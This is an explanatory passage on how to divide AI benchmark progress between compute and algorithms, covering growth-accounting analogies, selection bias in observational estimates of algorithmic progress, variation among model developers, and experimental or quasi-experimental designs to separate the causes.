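Suppose α is one third and technology rises by 0.30 in log units. If investors keep capital in proportion to output, capital per worker and output per worker both end up 0.30 higher. Conventional accounting attributes 0.10 of the output increase to capital, which is a third of capital's own increase, and the other 0.20 to technology.

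In 1997 the economists Peter Klenow and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare argued for a different division in a study of why some countries are richer than others. They rewrote the equation in terms of the ratio of capital to output:

output per worker = (capital ÷ output)^(α ÷ (1−α)) × technology

In the example, capital and output grow together, so their ratio does not change and technology gets credit for the whole 0.30. Capital gets credit only when it grows more than output, for instance because a country starts to save more.

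The equivalent for benchmark records is to return to deep learning whatever part of the growth in compute it caused. If m is that part, then

total effect on the slope = d + m × β × (g₂ − g₁)

Here d is the input-adjusted slope change, β is the scaling exponent and g₂ − g₁ is the change in compute growth. With the exponents converted to top-5 error, compute explained 30 to 50% of the ImageNet slope change. If none of the faster growth in compute was a response to deep learning, the method and any other causes account for the remaining 50 to 70%. If half of the faster growth was a response, they account for 75 to 85%. If all of it was, compute was not an independent cause of any of the slope change.

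The parallel does not extend to finding m. In the standard growth model, capital settles at a fixed ratio to output when people save a constant share of their income, so theory gives the size of the response. There is no comparable rule for how much compute a laboratory will buy when ImageNet error falls by a point.

Both divisions are valid because they answer different questions. A forecaster who expects spending on compute to slow needs to know the effect of compute itself, regardless of why people first bought it. Someone asking what would have happened without deep learning also has to remove the spending it attracted.

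### When developers choose compute by results

Controlling for compute can give a wrong answer even when an analyst wants only the direct effect. The method works if no unmeasured factor affects both a system's compute and its error, but developers usually test an idea in small experiments before deciding how much compute to give it.

Ho and colleagues fitted an equation to about 230 language models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3). They assumed that algorithms improve over time but that all developers have equally good algorithms at any one date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that this would rule out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI in the same year.

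Whitfill simplifies the problem to one input, the amount of training data. Let r be the amount by which hidden algorithm quality rises, in log units, for each log unit of data beyond what the date predicts. Whitfill's proof then gives

estimated exponent = true exponent × (1 + r)

estimated progress = (p − g × r) ÷ (1 + r)

Here p is the true yearly rate of algorithmic progress and g is the yearly growth in the log of data. If developers with better algorithms also use more data, r is positive. The regression then credits data with some of what the algorithms did, and estimated progress is too low. If r is negative, estimated progress is too high. (The result requires r to be above −1, and data, its returns and algorithms all to be positive or growing in the usual way.)

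Whitfill gives reasons why r could be positive or negative. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, which would make r positive. But a company whose algorithms are good enough to beat its competitors with a modest dataset has less reason to collect a huge one, which would make r negative.

To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill simulated results using the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' study, with true progress set at 45% a year. The regression estimated progress of only 16.5% a year when hidden quality had a correlation of 0.5 with data, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. These figures depend on how much hidden quality varies, which Whitfill had to assume. They fit the formula above if r is about 0.25 in the first case and −0.25 in the second, so even mild selection can bias the estimate this much.

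The same bias affects a test for the deep learning break. If promising methods received more compute, the estimated exponent is too high and the adjustment removes too much of the break, which favours the input view. The opposite pattern favours the method view. The ImageNet exponents also come from published networks whose developers chose the compute. If r could lie anywhere between −0.25 and 0.25 for these networks too, compute would explain about 24 to 67% of the slope change, instead of 30 to 50%.

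### Is the bias large in practice?

Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithm fixed avoid this selection. Whitfill notes that such experiments give a data exponent of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' observational estimate is about 0.04. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so a first-pass calculation suggests that Ho and colleagues overstated algorithmic progress about ninefold. Whitfill warns that the two results could differ for many other reasons.

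Selection alone is in fact an unlikely explanation for the whole gap. To turn 0.37 into 0.04, r would have to be −0.89, which means that a developer with 10% more data than expected would have algorithms almost 9% worse at using it. The formula for progress then gives an even stranger result. Ho and colleagues' coefficients imply that algorithms improved the use of data by about 0.9 log units a year. Correcting this for an r of −0.89 gives

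p = 0.11 × 0.9 − 0.89 × g ≈ 0.10 − 0.89 × g

This figure is negative if datasets grew by more than about 12% a year, as they surely did, which would mean that algorithms got worse every year.

Ho and colleagues had offered another explanation before Whitfill wrote. Their estimates imply that loss falls with compute at an exponent of about 0.05. Experiments by Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 found 0.048, while later experiments by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues imply about 0.3. The two experimental curves differ greatly for very small and very large models but have similar slopes in between. About 80% of the models with known compute are in that middle range, between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, so it is hard to distinguish the two exponents using these data.

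This weakens the comparison, though it does not show that 0.05 is right. One set of controlled experiments agrees with the observational estimate, so a low exponent alone is not a sign of selection. To check their estimates, Ho and colleagues also added a floor for the loss, which they had left out, and their exponents hardly changed.

Another comparison suggests the opposite bias. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* got its estimate of sixfold yearly progress by comparing models within families. When the paper used all models with known compute instead, two versions of the calculation gave 3.5-fold and 2.7-fold yearly progress. This method was expected to overstate compute's contribution, because larger models often have better algorithms too.

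Ho and colleagues also tested for a break after adjusting for inputs. They let the rate of algorithmic progress change at the start of a single year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every date, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017, the year the transformer was introduced. They do not consider this strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and they say the test could easily miss a smaller one.

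### How much do developers and models differ?

Selection can cause a large bias only if algorithm quality varies a lot among models released at the same time. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured this variation across 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They predicted each model's log odds on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, from its training compute, release period and developer. The shares below describe differences in scores across the models.

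| Source of the difference | Share, all models |
|---|---|
| Training compute | 32% |
| Progress shared by all developers | about 7% |
| Developer | 14% |
| Single model | 47% |

Shared progress is the only kind of algorithmic progress in Ho and colleagues' equation, but the developer and the individual model together account for almost nine times as much of the difference. In samples limited to the major developers, the developer's share was as high as 34%, and the individual model's was between 32% and 39%.

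Shared progress made models 7.5 times more efficient in their use of compute over the period, but the most efficient developer needed only about one-sixtieth as much compute as small developers to reach the same score. Among models from a single developer, after adjusting for release date, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th.

Some of this variation comes from factors other than algorithm quality. The share for individual models is the variation the regression could not explain, so it includes errors in the compute figures and tuning for particular tasks. A developer can also look efficient because it trains small models on text written by a larger one, whose compute is not counted in the small model's total. The compute figures for large proprietary models are outside estimates, although Mertens and colleagues got similar results without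 them.

The gaps are large enough for serious selection bias, but the regression cannot show whether it occurred. Least squares, the standard fitting method, always makes the unexplained part of the scores uncorrelated with compute, even if true algorithm quality is correlated with it. The developer effects suggest that developers that built larger models tended to be less efficient, which would make r negative, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from no relationship.

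How much of the record's improvement is attributed to compute also depends on which models are used to estimate the return on compute. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best-scoring models of the first and last periods, compute grew about 5,000-fold and the log odds of a correct answer rose by 2.5. Mertens and colleagues attribute 2.9 to compute, which exceeds the entire gain because GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model. They use the return across all 809 models, 0.79 for each tenfold increase in compute. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, the return was only 0.47. At that rate, compute would account for 1.7, or about 70% of the gain.

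### Designs that could separate the causes

Assigning compute at random would prevent promising methods from getting more of it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. Because this would be expensive, the paper suggests using AI agents in place of some human researchers. A still cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If the gain from doubling both were much larger than the sum of the separate gains, that would support the view that researchers and compute are complements, although managers' guesses are weaker evidence than an experiment.

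For the 2012 break, training Fisher vectors and convolutional networks at the same fixed levels of compute would measure deep learning's direct effect without selection bias. The total effect would remain unknown, because the experiment would not show how much compute laboratories would have bought if deep learning had failed.

An outside shock to the supply of compute could replace random assignment. Whitfill suggests looking for an instrument that changes how much compute developers use but not the quality of their algorithms. Suppose a computing centre allocated time by lottery, and the winners used ten times as much compute as the losers and made 22% fewer errors. The exponent would be −ln(0.78) ÷ ln(10), or about 0.11, and the winners' skill could not explain the difference in errors.

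Improvements in GPUs before 2012 come close to such a shock, since neural networks did not cause them. But cheaper chips also let researchers run more experiments, some of which led to better algorithms. An analyst who used GPU prices as an instrument would credit compute with those algorithms too. A lottery has the same weakness if the winners can spend their time developing methods as well as training a final system.

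Comparing fields that adopted deep learning at different dates could measure its total effect. Deep networks reached speech recognition between 2009 and 2012, the ImageNet competition in 2012 and Go around 2015, while researchers in all three fields could buy the same GPUs. If deep learning caused the breaks, each field's records should have sped up when that field switched. If the cause was cheap chips, the speedup would have come at about the same time everywhere, including in fields that still used older methods.

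The calculation takes the change in a field that adopts deep learning and subtracts the change over the same years in fields that have not adopted it. If the yearly fall in log error rises by 0.30 in the adopting field and by 0.10 in the others, the estimated effect of adoption is 0.20. The analyst does not control for the field's own compute or researchers, so the estimate includes the effect of any growth in them that adoption caused. The effect of cheaper chips cancels out if they would have helped both groups equally with their old methods.

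The main difficulty is that fields did not adopt deep learning at random times. A field may switch when it finally has enough data, so its record might have started improving faster that year anyway. Later adopters also start with better networks and experienced researchers, some of whom may come from the comparison fields. A field that has already switched is also a poor comparison for later ones, because its record may still be speeding up.
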